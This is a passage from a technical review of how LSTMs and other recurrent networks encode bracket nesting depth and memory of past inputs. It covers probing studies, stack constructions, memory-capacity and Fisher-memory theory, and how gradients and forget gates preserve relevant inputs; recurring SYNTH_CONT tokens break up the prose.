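The last two rows are identical, although one has depth 1 and the other depth 2. No probe could tell them apart, yet the solver never makes a mistake. In both cases the next closing bracket is curly. A second closing bracket can follow directly only in the string that began with a square bracket, and the next bit gives the right answer. The task specifies when a bracket is closing, so the solver never has to determine whether any bracket is open. A linear probe could still do better than guessing the average depth, because many 1s in the row are possible only in a deeply nested string.

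A language model, which predicts the next symbol, doesn't get this help. It must detect when no brackets are open, because a closing bracket is impossible at that point, and a string can end only at depth zero. To detect this at every later step, it must store the depth itself.

LSTMs trained in this way do make depth easy to read. Shibata, Uchiumi and Mochihashi (2020), in *How LSTM Encodes Syntax*, trained language models on newspaper sentences whose grammatical trees they had written out as brackets. In a model that read only brackets of a single type, one entry of the cell vector had a correlation of 0.9969 with the depth. The correlation was 0.9978 when the words were included and 0.9995 for programs in Lisp, a programming language full of nested parentheses. The gates had settled close to their extreme values, so this entry changed by about 1 at each bracket. It was also close to −2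 at the end of every sentence, so the model could use it to detect the end of a sentence, which the models predicted almost perfectly.

Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) used *LSTMVis*, a tool for looking at hidden states, to study a task that requires tracking nesting depth. Their strings contain parentheses nested up to four levels deep and digits that match the current level, as in `(1(22)1)`. They trained an LSTM with two layers of 300 units to predict the next symbol. Its cell values changed mostly at parentheses, and several stayed high throughout stretches at level four. This evidence is visual, with no probe score, and the state is likely to contain the depth anyway, since the model can't predict the digits without it.

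The closest comparison is Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal's *On the Practical Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks to Recognize Hierarchical Languages* (2020). Their LSTM read strings with two bracket types, as in Sennhauser and Berwick's experiment, but had to predict every symbol that could come next. A single-layer probe recovered the depth from the cell vector with 100% accuracy on new strings.

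The difference in task therefore predicts the difference in results. Several other explanations fit less well:

- **The part of the state.** Shibata and colleagues could read depth from c, but the corresponding entry of h was scattered. Sennhauser and Berwick gave their probe both vectors, so it had access to c.
- **The number of bracket types.** With two types, Bhattamishra and colleagues still read depth perfectly. When Shibata and colleagues gave each kind of phrase its own brackets, no single entry tracked depth so closely, but a weighted sum of entries still had a correlation of 0.983 with the nesting of verb phrases.
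- **The size of the network.** Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019), in *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, found that an LSTM with one unit can learn to count open brackets of a single type.

The difference in results is also smaller than it looks, because the studies use different scores. A trained probe should do at least as well as always guessing the average depth, so that guess was probably off by at least 7 levels on average on these strings. The probe on the 50-unit network had an average error of 1.34, less than a fifth of that. If the errors and the depths have distributions of similar shape, the correlation is about 0.98. The probe would then leave about 4% of the variance in depth unexplained, compared with 0.6% for the weakest of Shibata and colleagues' three single entries. So "marginally" is too strong a word for the larger networks, which kept a rough depth but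 not an exact count.

None of these studies changed only the task. Sennhauser and Berwick's strings may also have been more deeply nested than the others, which would make exact depth harder to predict. A direct test would be to train two identical LSTMs on the same strings, giving the second an extra output for whether any bracket is open. If the depth error fell sharply only in the second network, the task would be the cause.

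Suzgun and colleagues partially tested this by training a 4-unit LSTM to predict only the last closing bracket of a complete string. Exactly one bracket is open at that point, so a solver can use just a counter and one stored bracket type, which it updates whenever a bracket opens while the count is zero. The LSTM reached perfect accuracy, and its cell values looked like a complex form of counting. Here too the network had to predict only a bracket type, but the depth was useful for finding it.

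### Did the network learn rules or statistics?

Sennhauser and Berwick argue that their network learned which characters matter without learning the grammar. They base this on how it handled distances and depths missing from its training data. They trained 10-unit networks on every second possible distance (2, 6, 10 and so on) and tested them on the ones in between. The error was on average 5.4 times as high on the new distances as on the familiar ones. When they trained on odd depths and tested on even ones, the error was 5.9 times as high.

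Larger networks did worse by this measure, with errors 8.1 to 14.3 times as high. Networks generalised much less well, or not at all, when training left out a random half of the distances or depths, or all those above a threshold. The starting weights made little difference. Across 100 runs of a 10-unit network, the best result on new distances was worse than almost all the results on familiar ones.

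They then argue that the network had not learned the correct rules, since it would otherwise have generalised. They rule out lack of capacity as the reason, because a 50-unit network has 11,200 trainable parameters and the rules need at most 50 bits of working memory. They conclude that the LSTM had found a "sequential statistical approximation" to the rule-based solution.

The tests on in-between values support this conclusion best. A procedure that handles depths 5 and 7 by tracking open brackets should handle depth 6 equally well. Failure at depths beyond those in training is weaker evidence, because any network of fixed size and precision must fail at some depth, even if it follows the grammar perfectly until then.

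It is also hard to tell from the ratios how often the network was wrong. As a rough illustration, 14.3 times the 50-unit network's ordinary error of 0.38% is about 5.4%. A network with that error would still be right about 95% of the time on distances it had never been trained on, which is hard to explain by memorisation. It would have learned something general but inexact, a possibility that the choice between "rules or statistics" excludes.

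### Can an LSTM hold a stack?

Two years later, Hewitt and colleagues proved that an LSTM can follow the bracket rules exactly if the nesting depth is limited. Their construction divides the cell vector into slots, one for each level of nesting. When an opening bracket arrives, the input gate opens only at the first empty slot and writes the bracket's type there, while the forget gate keeps the other slots. When a closing bracket arrives, the forget gate erases the last full slot. The output gate lets only the last full slot through to h, because it determines the type of the next closing bracket.

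For the string `{ [ { } ] [` from earlier, the cell vector would go through these states:

| Symbol read | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot visible in h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `{` | curly | empty | empty | 1 |
| `[` | curly | square | empty | 2 |
| `{` | curly | square | curly | 3 |
| `}` | curly | square | empty | 2 |
| `]` | curly | empty | empty | 1 |
| `[` | curly | square | empty | 2 |

For k bracket types and at most m open brackets, the construction needs this many units, with the logarithm to base 2 and rounded up:

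```
units = 3m · ⌈log k⌉ − m
```

With two types this comes to 2m, so 20 units can hold ten open brackets and 50 units can hold 25. The number of units needed grows in proportion to depth, whereas Sennhauser and Berwick's trained networks had to grow exponentially. An LSTM can therefore represent a much smaller solution than the ones training found.

In the stack construction, a closed bracket disappears in a single step, so a probe for irrelevant types would be at chance at every lag. Sennhauser and Berwick's networks lost irrelevant brackets more gradually, and the 20-unit network still allowed better than chance recovery at lag 3. With two bracket types, a full slot in the construction can contain one 1 and one 0, so the sum of the cell vector is exactly the depth. The trained networks did not keep depth this precisely, and whatever list they kept was in a different form.

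Training can come close to the ideal when the nesting depth is small. Hewitt and colleagues trained LSTMs of exactly the size their formula gives, on languages with 2 to 128 bracket types and a maximum depth of 3 or 5. After 20 million training symbols, the error on closing brackets was below one in 10,000, even on strings up to twice as long as the longest in training. For the larger languages, the training data included only a small fraction of the possible lists of open brackets, so the networks could not have learned a separate response to each list.

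### Depth is a harder limit than length

Bhattamishra and colleagues separated the effects of length and depth. They trained LSTMs on strings of 2 to 50 characters with two bracket types. In one version the depth was unrestricted, and in the other it never exceeded 10, in training or in testing. A string counted as correct only if the network predicted the right set of possible next symbols at every step:

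| Length of test strings | Unrestricted depth | Depth up to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–50 | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| 52–100 | 75.1% | 99.6% |
| 102–150 | not tested | 96.0% |

When nesting depth was limited, the LSTM handled nearly all strings two to three times as long as the longest it had trained on. Longer strings are a problem mainly because they allow deeper nesting. In a separate test, accuracy fell gradually as the depth rose beyond the training limit of 15.

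Their theoretical construction suggests why depth is costly. It stores an entire stack in one number v between 0 and 1. For a new bracket of type I, which is 0 or 1, the updates are:

```
open:    v → v/4 + I/2 + 1/4
close:   v → 4v − 2I − 1
```

Each new opening bracket shrinks the contribution of all older ones to a quarter of its size, and closing that bracket restores it. After ten further openings, an old bracket's contribution is about a millionth of its original size, and rounding errors can erase it. Long rows of shallow pairs don't cause this loss, because each closing bracket reverses the shrinking caused by its opening bracket. Trained LSTMs may not use this code, but any code that packs more brackets into the same numbers needs finer distinctions between their values.

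Bhattamishra and colleagues could also read the open brackets themselves from the state, with one linear classifier for each place in the list, even on strings of up to 150 characters. However, they trained the classifiers together with the LSTM, so the classifiers' errors shaped its weights. The result shows that an LSTM can keep a readable list while doing its task, but not that it would keep one without being trained to. Sennhauser and Berwick's frozen network is better evidence on that point.

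### Why do the studies disagree?

Bhattamishra and colleagues report 99.5% for strings of familiar length, which contradicts an earlier result. Suzgun and colleagues gave the same kind of task to LSTMs with 4 units, and the best of ten runs got only 48.24% of short strings and 1.46% of long ones right. Their LSTMs were perfect or nearly perfect on both lengths when there was only one type of bracket, where counting is enough. Suzgun and colleagues concluded that LSTMs can count but can't learn to use a stack.

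Bhattamishra and colleagues suggest that more extensive tuning explains their better result, and they also report good solutions with as few as 8 units. Network size may have contributed too. By Hewitt and colleagues' formula, a 4-unit LSTM has slots for only two open brackets when there are two bracket types, so it would need a denser code to handle deeper nesting.

Researchers have also built networks with an explicit stack. In the same year as Sennhauser and Berwick, Bernardy used a similar task, in which the network predicts the next bracket given that it is a closing one. He compared LSTMs and GRUs with his own design, RUSS, whose units have stack-like states. RUSS had no trouble with longer and deeper strings, but Suzgun and colleagues, who describe the comparison in *Memory-Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn Generalized Dyck Languages* (2019), consider RUSS too specialised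 for ordinary language modelling.

Dave and colleagues later showed that success also depends on chance and on the choice of test. They trained LSTMs to accept or reject whole strings of up to 40 symbols, then tested them on strings of 41 to 500. With two bracket types, the best of ten runs reached 98.65% accuracy, but the average was 87.35%, with a standard deviation of 8.3 points.

Easy tests can hide the problem. Dave and colleagues also used a simpler language, in which a block of a's is followed by equally long blocks of b's and c's. The LSTMs classified 99% of strings correctly on average when the incorrect strings were random, but only 74% when those strings had the right structure and slightly wrong counts. In an LSTM trained on a single bracket type, Dave and colleagues saw that the cell vector kept a count of consecutive opening brackets but lost it at a closing bracket. They attribute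 this to the training objective, which rewards correct classification at the end of the string but does not directly reward keeping the count stable along the way. By contrast, Suzgun and colleagues' networks, which counted well, had to predict the possible next symbols at every step.

*Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* (Takashiro, Koyama and colleagues, 2026) uses a task very close to Sennhauser and Berwick's. At every position, the network outputs the closing bracket that would match the most recent unclosed bracket, or a star if nothing is open. There are 30 bracket types, at most five brackets are open at a time, and the training strings have at most 40 symbols. The hardest test strings contain long runs of pairs that close immediately after opening, so the network has to remember an early open bracket while it reads many irrelevant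 ones.

LSTMs and Mamba-2 models began to fail on strings slightly longer than those they were trained on. A recurrent model that updates its state five times for each symbol, using the same weights each time, kept an accuracy of about 80% up to length 100,000. Takashiro and colleagues froze the networks and used linear probes to read each open bracket by its place in the list of open brackets. On the unfamiliar strings, the probes recovered the list more accurately from the model with repeated updates than from the baselines. Hewitt and colleagues' formula implies that an LSTM with 70 units could hold every possible list in this language without error at any length. The LSTMs trained on short strings did not learn such a solution, even though the task required it.

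## How fast do inputs fade with age, before and after training?

Sennhauser and Berwick's LSTM lost information about closed brackets within about ten characters, but they didn't compare it with an untrained network. Every new input changes the state, so older inputs may fade even in a network that hasn't been trained to drop them. This is simplest to measure in a network with random weights that reads independent random numbers. No task makes any input more relevant than another, and no input helps predict the next, so the inputs differ only in age.

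### Memory capacity

Jaeger proposed a measure for this case in 2002. He was studying echo state networks, in which the recurrent weights stay random and researchers train only a linear readout of the state. Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2024), in *Memory of recurrent networks*, define the memory capacity at lag k as the share of an input's variance that the best linear readout recovers k steps later:

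```
MC(k) = 1 − min over w of  E[(x_{t-k} − w·h_t)²] / Var(x)
MC    = MC(0) + MC(1) + MC(2) + ...
```

The readout w is a linear probe for lag k, and E is the average over inputs. A capacity of 1 means the probe recovers the input exactly, and 0 means it does no better than always guessing the mean.

Jaeger showed that for independent inputs the total lies between 1 and N, the number of units. In a linear network, h_t = A h_{t-1} + b x_t, the reason takes three lines. An input enters the state as the vector b, and k steps later its trace is A^k b. If the inputs have variance 1, the covariance matrix G of the state is built from these traces:

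```
G     = Σ_k (A^k b)(A^k b)ᵀ
MC(k) = (A^k b)ᵀ G⁻¹ (A^k b)
MC    = trace(G⁻¹ Σ_k (A^k b)(A^k b)ᵀ) = trace(G⁻¹ G) = N
```

The argument requires that traces fade over time and together span all N dimensions. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution meet the second condition with probability 1. A random linear network of 20 units whose traces fade therefore has a total capacity of exactly 20, and its weights determine only how this total is spread over the lags.

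Capacity can be spread across lags in very different ways. A delay line of 20 units, in which each unit copies its neighbour's previous value, recovers the inputs at lags 0 to 19 perfectly and nothing older. If the units form a ring and each connection has a weight of 0.9, the capacity is 0.985 at each of the first 20 lags and 0.015 at each of the next 20. With a weight of 0.99, it is 0.33 at each of the first 20 lags, 0.22 at each of the next 20 and 0.15 at each of the 20 after that.

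However, the curve can never rise with age. Any linear readout of h_t is a readout of h_{t-1} plus some multiple of x_t, and x_t is unrelated to the older inputs, so it can only add error. The bracket task requires keeping a symbol from five steps ago while losing the four that came after it, which a linear network reading independent inputs can't do because it treats every input the same way. To keep some inputs and drop others, a network needs gates or some other nonlinearity.

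### A network with one unit

The trade-off between recent and old inputs is easiest to see with a single unit:

```
h_t = a h_{t-1} + x_t = x_t + a x_{t-1} + a² x_{t-2} + ...
```

Here a is between 0 and 1. For uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, the variance of h_t is 1/(1 − a²) and its covariance with x_{t-k} is a^k. The best linear readout recovers the squared covariance divided by the variance:

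```
MC(k) = (1 − a²) a^(2k)
```

These values sum to 1 whatever a is:

| a | Lag 0 | Lag 5 | Lag 10 | Lag 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.066 | 0.023 | under 0.001 |
| 0.99 | 0.020 | 0.018 | 0.016 | 0.007 |

When the unit remembers inputs for longer, it retains less about recent ones. Raising a from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the input from ten steps ago detectable, but the share of the newest input's variance that a linear readout recovers falls from 75% to 19%. Even with a = 0.953, the best value for recovering the input from ten steps ago, the readout recovers only 3.5% of that input's variance, because the unit also carries all the newer inputs.

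Memory capacity counts only what a linear readout can recover, which may be much less than the state contains. Suppose each input is +1 for a curly bracket or −1 for a square one, and a is one half. All the older inputs together contribute less than 1 to the state, so the sign of h_t is the newest input. Subtracting that input and doubling the result gives h_{t-1}, whose sign is the input before it. Repeating these steps recovers every input back to the first, so the state contains the whole sequence even though the total capacity is 1. But as with Bhattamishra and colleagues' stack in a single number, errors in the state limit how far back this works.

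### Memory in a noisy network

Ganguli, Huh and Sompolinsky (2008), in *Memory traces in dynamical systems*, therefore studied linear networks with fresh random noise in every unit at every step. Their measure is the Fisher memory curve, J(k):

```
h_t  = A h_{t-1} + b x_t + noise
C    = Σ_j A^j (A^j)ᵀ
J(k) = (A^k b)ᵀ C⁻¹ (A^k b)
```

The noise has variance 1 and b has length 1. C is the covariance of the noise accumulated in the state, so J(k) measures what remains of an old input relative to that noise. If all the other inputs are known, no unbiased estimate of x_{t-k} can have a variance below 1/J(k). Accumulated noise lowers Fisher memory in the way that interference between inputs lowers memory capacity. With one unit, both measures equal (1 − a²) a^(2k), because inputs and noise accumulate in the same way.

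With more units, the result depends on whether A is normal, meaning that it has a full set of mutually perpendicular eigenvectors, as rotations and symmetric matrices do. Ganguli and colleagues proved that the total of J(k) over all lags is exactly 1 for every normal network, so a normal network of 100 units has the same total as one unit. For any network of N units, the total is at most N.

Some non-normal networks come close to N because they amplify a signal for a while before it dies out, as Orhan and Pitkow (2019), in *Improved Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks with Sequential Non-Normal Dynamics*, explain. Normal networks can't do this. The simplest example is a chain in which each unit passes its value to the next, multiplied by a gain g, and the input enters at the first unit. After k steps the signal has grown by g^k and stands in unit k + 1, together with noise that entered at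 each of the units up to that point:

```
J(k) = g^(2k) / (1 + g² + g⁴ + ... + g^(2k))      for k < N
```

Lecture slides by Ganguli give the growth rates in the last column, and the formula gives the other values for a chain of 100 units:

| Gain | J(0) | J(10) | Total | As the chain gets longer, the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | under 0.001 | 1.3 | levels off |
| 1 | 1 | 0.09 | 5.2 | grows like log N |
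| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 75.3 | grows in proportion to N |

A gain above 1 helps because noise that enters late in the chain is amplified fewer times than the signal. But with a gain of 2, the last of the 100 units would have to reach about 10^30 times the input. Real units saturate; the output of tanh, for example, never exceeds 1. For saturating units, Ganguli and colleagues lower the limit from N to the square root of N, or 10 for a network of 100 units.

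Training can move a network towards such chains. Orhan and Pitkow trained simple recurrent networks that started with orthogonal, and therefore normal, weight matrices. In every network that learned its task, the matrix became non-normal, and connections from units that peaked early to units that peaked later were stronger on average than those in the reverse direction. Networks that started as chains also learned more easily. When the task was to copy ten symbols after a delay of several hundred steps, 46 of 462 training runs that started with chains succeeded, compared with none that started with normal matrices. Starting with a chain gave LSTMs no such advantage. Their candidate content weights developed the chain pattern during training, but the weights of their three gates did not.

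The 2008 theory describes a network that has been running indefinitely and whose signals die out. *Finite-Horizon Fisher Memory in Two-Sided Power-Bounded Recurrent Systems* (Lee, 2026) analyses the first n steps, which also covers networks that never lose a signal. For any n, the totals for N perpendicular choices of the input vector b add up to exactly N. In a normal network, every input vector has a total of exactly 1. A non-normal network can have higher totals for some input vectors only if it has lower totals for others. In the chain with a gain of 2, the total is 75.3 when the input enters at the first unit, and the totals for the other 99 units add up to 24.7.

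Lee's analysis also shows that continuing noise gradually obscures old and recent inputs equally in a network that preserves signals perfectly. A pure rotation leaves every trace at full length, but after n steps the noise in each direction has a variance of n, so J(k) is 1/n for every lag. After 100 steps, the first input and the latest are equally hard to read, since J(k) is 0.01 for both. Lee proves that J(k) stays within constant factors of 1/n whenever signals neither grow without limit nor shrink towards zero.

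*Information dynamics and Memory in Neural Networks through Fisher Information Diffusion*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, adds a related condition for networks with structured or non-normal connections. For reliable memory, these networks need a largest eigenvalue close to 1 in magnitude, and their input and output weights must also line up with directions in which the dynamics are stable.

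### Errors in measuring memory

In theory, almost every random linear network has a total capacity of N, but published measurements often differ from this. Some researchers have used such measurements to recommend sparse connections or particular network layouts. Ballarin and colleagues attribute the disagreement to numerical errors, which can make the measured capacity too high or too low.

Estimates from the exact formula come out too low because it requires inverting G. In a random network, later traces soon point in nearly the same directions as earlier ones, so the state hardly varies in some other directions. In networks of moderate size, the variance in those directions can fall below 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, the precision of standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. The software then treats it as zero, and the network seems to have fewer than N dimensions of memory.

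Researchers overestimate capacity when they simulate the network for T steps and estimate capacity from the same data. For a network of N units, this adds about N/(T − k) to the estimate at lag k, even if the state holds no information about that input. With 100 units, 1,000 steps and 500 lags, the error totals about 69, on top of a true total capacity of 100. With 10,000 steps, it is still about 5.

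Ballarin and colleagues avoid both errors by computing the capacities from a singular value decomposition of the traces b, Ab, A²b and so on, which requires neither simulated inputs nor the inverse of G. They also prove that in these linear networks the capacity at each lag doesn't depend on the input vector b, so they can average the results over many random choices of b to reduce the remaining numerical error.

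The same errors can affect any linear probe. Orhan and Pitkow measured how well a linear readout recovers an input from 99 steps earlier in untrained networks of 100 units. They found that a nonlinearity lowers the score much as noise does, and that a chain scores higher than a random orthogonal network. They fitted the readout to 250 trials. If they also computed the score on those trials, as their description suggests, a state with no information about the input would still score about 0.4. The scores would then be too high, but the ranking may well be right because both networks would get the same boost. Scoring the probe on states that weren't used to fit it removes this error.

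Underestimating how much a hidden state retains is harder to avoid than overestimating it. An old input may remain only in a direction in which the state barely varies, so a probe needs very large weights to read it. Probe training commonly penalises large weights, which makes such an input look lost. Rescaling each unit separately doesn't solve the problem if the direction mixes many units.

It is less clear whether these inputs are remembered in any useful sense. Most networks compute with 32 bits per number or fewer, and the rounding acts as noise. If the trace of an input is smaller than the rounding error, the network can't use it. Ballarin and colleagues are right that no design can raise the theoretical total memory of a linear network above N, and that most random designs already reach N. But designs with the same total may differ in how much memory survives noise, and Fisher memory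 is a better measure of that.

### Word memory in trained and untrained LSTMs

The theory doesn't settle how training changes a language model's memory, because language models are nonlinear and the words in a sentence are far from independent. To measure the change directly, Zhang and Bowman trained LSTMs of similar size on four tasks: predicting the next word, translating English into German, reproducing the input sentence (autoencoding) and predicting the neighbouring sentences. The training sets ranged from 1 million to 63 million sentences, except for translation, where the largest had 5 million. Most of the networks read each sentence in both directions, with two layers and 500 units per direction. The untrained LSTM had random weights between −0.1 and 0.1 and biases of zero.

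The probe had one hidden layer of 1,000 units. It took the state of one LSTM layer at one step as input and predicted the word a fixed number of steps away. The probe did worse with every trained LSTM than with the untrained one.

The starting weights help explain why the untrained LSTM did so well. They are so small that the weighted sum inside each gate is typically within about 0.1 of zero, so every gate stays close to one half. The cell vector then loses about half of its content at each step, like the single unit with a = 0.5. The recurrent weights feed some of that content back in, and by a rough calculation the trace of a word shrinks to about 0.6 of its size per step. After ten steps, less than 1% of it is left. But rounding is the only noise, and the trace is spread over hundreds of units, so a probe can still detect quite small traces. The trace also fades at almost the same rate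 for every word.

In both trained and untrained networks, the first layer was better for the immediate neighbours of the current word, while the second tended to be better for more distant words. The difference was clearest without training, and in untrained stacks of up to four layers the accuracy curves became flatter from one layer to the next. Halving at each step produces this pattern by itself. If we ignore the recurrent weights, the trace of a word at lag k has these relative sizes:

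```
first layer:    (1/2)^k
second layer:   (k + 1) (1/2)^k
```

The factor k + 1 arises because the word can pass from the first layer to the second at any of k + 1 steps. The trace of a word five steps back is 3% as strong as the newest word's in the first layer and 19% as strong in the second. So a deeper network can have a longer memory in its upper layers without any training.

Zhang and Bowman also used probes to predict two kinds of grammatical label for the current word. The part of speech has 45 possible values. The supertag, with 1,327 values, describes how the word combines with its neighbours. The table gives the accuracy for the better layer of each network, with the probe trained on all of the labelled sentences or on 1% of them:

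| | Part of speech, all data | Part of speech, 1% | Supertag, all data | Supertag, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common label for each word | 89.9% | 81.8% | 71.6% | 62.3% |
| Untrained LSTM | 93.8% | 74.5% | 85.4% | 62.0% |
| Two-way language model, 63 million sentences | 96.9% | 94.8% | 93.1% | 83.9% |

With all the data, the untrained LSTM is only 3 and 8 points behind. Zhang and Bowman attribute this to the probe identifying the neighbouring words from the untrained state and memorising which label goes with each combination. With 1% of the data, the probe is trained on too few combinations and does worse than assigning each word its most common label. The probe needs far fewer examples with the language model's states, so those states must contain grammatical information in a more direct form, even though the neighbouring words are harder to recover from them.

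### Did training make the networks forget?

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, interpret the result as forgetting caused by the training task. They write that an untrained network "is not forced to forget input information". Their own experiments support the general idea that the task determines what gets lost. In a transformer trained to predict the next word, information about the current word declines from the lower layers to the upper ones, while information about the next word increases. In a transformer trained to fill in masked words, information about the current word declines at first but returns in the top two layers. These changes occur between layers of trained transformers, so we can't infer from them how a recurrent state changes from step to step.

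The autoencoders are a problem for the simplest version of this account, because they have to reproduce the whole sentence and so every word is relevant. In some of them, the decoder receives only the encoder's final states, and it reproduces sentences almost perfectly, with a perplexity of 1.0 to 1.2, where 1 is perfect. Those final states must contain nearly all the words. Yet these networks also did worse than the untrained LSTM when a probe had to name nearby words. The two reading directions could each store part of the sentence, so that no single state has to contain every word. But training may also have made the words harder for the probe to decode without removing them.

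The output gate is one possible cause of this. In the untrained LSTM it is always about half open, so h is roughly half of c and a probe on h can recover everything in the cell. A trained LSTM can close the gate, so if Zhang and Bowman's probes read only h, as seems likely, they would have missed words held only in c. Probing h and c together would test this.

Random states may also be unusually easy to decode. In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) cite Cover's theorem that a nonlinear projection into a high-dimensional space tends to make classes linearly separable. They built sentence vectors of 4,096 numbers from pretrained word vectors, using only random weights. Across ten tests of sentence classification and similarity, the best random method scored on average 1.7 points below one well-known trained encoder and 0.4 points above another. These tests don't measure whether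 the exact words can be recovered, but the results confirm that random networks can keep a lot of usable information about a sentence.

Training might instead blur words by moving the vectors of similar words closer together. Zhang and Bowman's labelling results make this less likely to be the main cause. When the probe had all the data and read only the word vectors, before any LSTM layer, trained and untrained vectors gave nearly the same accuracy. Both came close to the best possible score for a probe that knows only the current word, so the trained vectors still kept words apart well enough for labelling.

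The size of the gap must also depend on the starting weights. Zhang and Bowman tried two sets of random weights, but drew both the same way. If the forget gate had started with a bias of 1, it would have kept about 73% of the cell state at each step instead of 50%, and the untrained LSTM would have had a different memory curve.

Finally, the word test averages over all words, whether or not the network still needed them. It therefore can't show whether the networks learned to forget mainly irrelevant words or whether training changed how the state stores words in general, making them all equally hard to decode.

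## Why does training protect relevant inputs and not irrelevant ones?

An untrained LSTM loses information about every word at almost the same rate, so selective memory has to come from training. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. The loss usually has no term for memory, so retaining an old input affects the loss only through later outputs.

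### Which histories must a state tell apart?

Call everything the network has read so far its history. Two histories are equivalent if every possible continuation has the same correct answers after both. This is the Nerode equivalence of formal language theory. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) defines it for the case where the question is whether a string belongs to a language L:

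```
w ≡ v   if, for every continuation z,   wz is in L exactly when vz is in L
```

A machine must use different states for histories in different classes, but it can use the same state for equivalent histories. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a machine with finitely many states can recognise a language exactly when the number of classes is finite. The smallest such machine has one state per class.

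In the bracket language, the class of a history is its list of open brackets, which is how Hewitt and colleagues define the states of a finite machine for it. With two bracket types and a depth of at most 3, the number of lists is:

```
1 (nothing open) + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15        log2(15) ≈ 3.9 bits
```

Strings that have broken the rules form a sixteenth class, which never comes up if all the strings are valid. The number of histories grows quickly with length, but the number of classes does not. For example, the 4,608 valid ways to begin a string with ten symbols fall into only five classes, because the depth after an even number of symbols is 0 or 2.

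The number of states needed also depends on the task. At this depth, the solver that stores a row of bits needs only three bits, or eight states, for Sennhauser and Berwick's task.

A network can keep the classes apart without storing each relevant input. van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained networks to report whether the number of 1s read so far is even or odd. Changing any past input changes the answer, so every input stays relevant, but there are only two classes. If the inputs are independent coin flips, a state that stores only "even" or "odd" contains no information about any single input once the network has read at least two. A probe for past inputs would then be at chance at every lag, even though the network had kept everything it needed. Brackets are a better test of memory because the class lists the types of the relevant inputs.

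The classes are not always easy to read from a trained network's states. In *Representing Formal Languages*, Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019) looked for a simple function from a network's states to those of the smallest machine for its language. The function they found could identify only a small group of states that the machine might be in, not the exact state. If the network answers perfectly, it must still distinguish the states within each group, perhaps in a form that a simple decoder can't read.

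### What does the gradient reward?

Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Let L_t be the loss at step t. By the chain rule, the effect of an input read k steps earlier is a product:

```
∂L_t/∂x_{t-k} = ∂L_t/∂h_t · J_t · J_{t-1} · ... · J_{t-k+1} · ∂h_{t-k}/∂x_{t-k}

J_j = ∂h_j/∂h_{j-1}
```

The matrix J_j, called a Jacobian, describes how a small change in one state alters the next. In *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012) write the gradient for the weights as a sum of terms that contain the same product of Jacobians. This product determines both how much a small change at step t − k affects the current state and how much of the error signal travels back to step t − k, where it could change the weights that stored the input.

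Suppose the string traced earlier continues with two closing brackets, becoming `{ [ { } ] [ ] }`. The network predicts the type of the last bracket from its state after step 7. If that state no longer encodes the first bracket's type, the best prediction is 50% for each type, so the average loss is one bit. A network that kept the type can bring this loss close to zero. The error passes back through six Jacobians to step 1, and gradient descent adjusts the weights so that more of the first bracket's trace survives.

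The network needs the type of the curly bracket opened at step 3 only to predict step 4, so training on errors there pushes it to keep that type for one step. After that, the pair is irrelevant. A network that has forgotten its type can reach exactly the same loss as one that remembers it, so forgetting produces no error for training to correct.

This explains why training doesn't protect irrelevant inputs, but not why a network would actively erase them. A network could copy every closed pair into spare units that don't affect its output, and its loss would be the same. If closed pairs fade anyway, one reason is that inputs fade by default, as they do in the untrained LSTM.

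Traces of irrelevant inputs can cause prediction errors in a network that hasn't finished learning. Pascanu and colleagues compare these inputs to noise that the network has to learn to ignore, and point out that it can learn this only from an error signal. But ignoring an input is easier than erasing it, because the output weights can change so that the trace no longer affects the prediction. A probe may then still find the trace in the hidden state.

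### How do gates protect and erase?

After k steps, the remaining fraction of an LSTM cell value written at step s is the product of k forget gate values:

```
remaining fraction = f_{s+1} · f_{s+2} · ... · f_{s+k}
```

| Forget gate at every step | After 1 step | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.11 | under 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.001 | under 0.001 |

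A gate of 0.8 looks fairly open, but it loses nearly nine tenths of a value in ten steps.

The same product is the gradient along the direct path from one cell vector to a later one, leaving aside the paths through h and the gates. A forget gate near 1 therefore preserves both the stored value and the error signal that travels back to the step where the network wrote it. Once the network holds a relevant value a little longer, the signal to hold it even longer becomes stronger. For example, the effect of one gate on what remains after ten steps is the product of the other nine, which is 0.13 if they are all 0.8 and 0.91 if they are all 0.99.

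The first LSTM had no forget gate. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, attributed the slow learning of long-term storage mostly to decaying error signals, and their memory units kept their content with a fixed multiplier of 1. But these units could not clear themselves. *Learning to Forget* explains that when the input is one continuous stream, the state can grow without limit until the network breaks down. The forget gate addresses this by letting a cell learn when to reset itself.

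A closing bracket is a natural trigger for a reset, but it must erase only the newest open bracket and leave the older ones alone. Suppose the cell has one slot per open bracket, as in Hewitt and colleagues' construction. A forget gate for slot j could use these weights:

```
f_j = σ(4.6 − 9.2 C + 9.2 A)

C = 1 if the new symbol is a closing bracket, otherwise 0
A = 1 if the newest open bracket is in a slot after j, otherwise 0
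```

| New symbol | Bracket in slot j | C | A | f_j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | newest | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Opening | older | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Closing | newest | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Closing | older | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |

The gate can get C from the new input and A from the previous output vector, because in this construction only the newest bracket's slot is visible in h. One closing bracket then removes 99% of the newest value and keeps 99% of each older one. Hewitt and colleagues use larger weights so that their gates are exactly 0 or 1.

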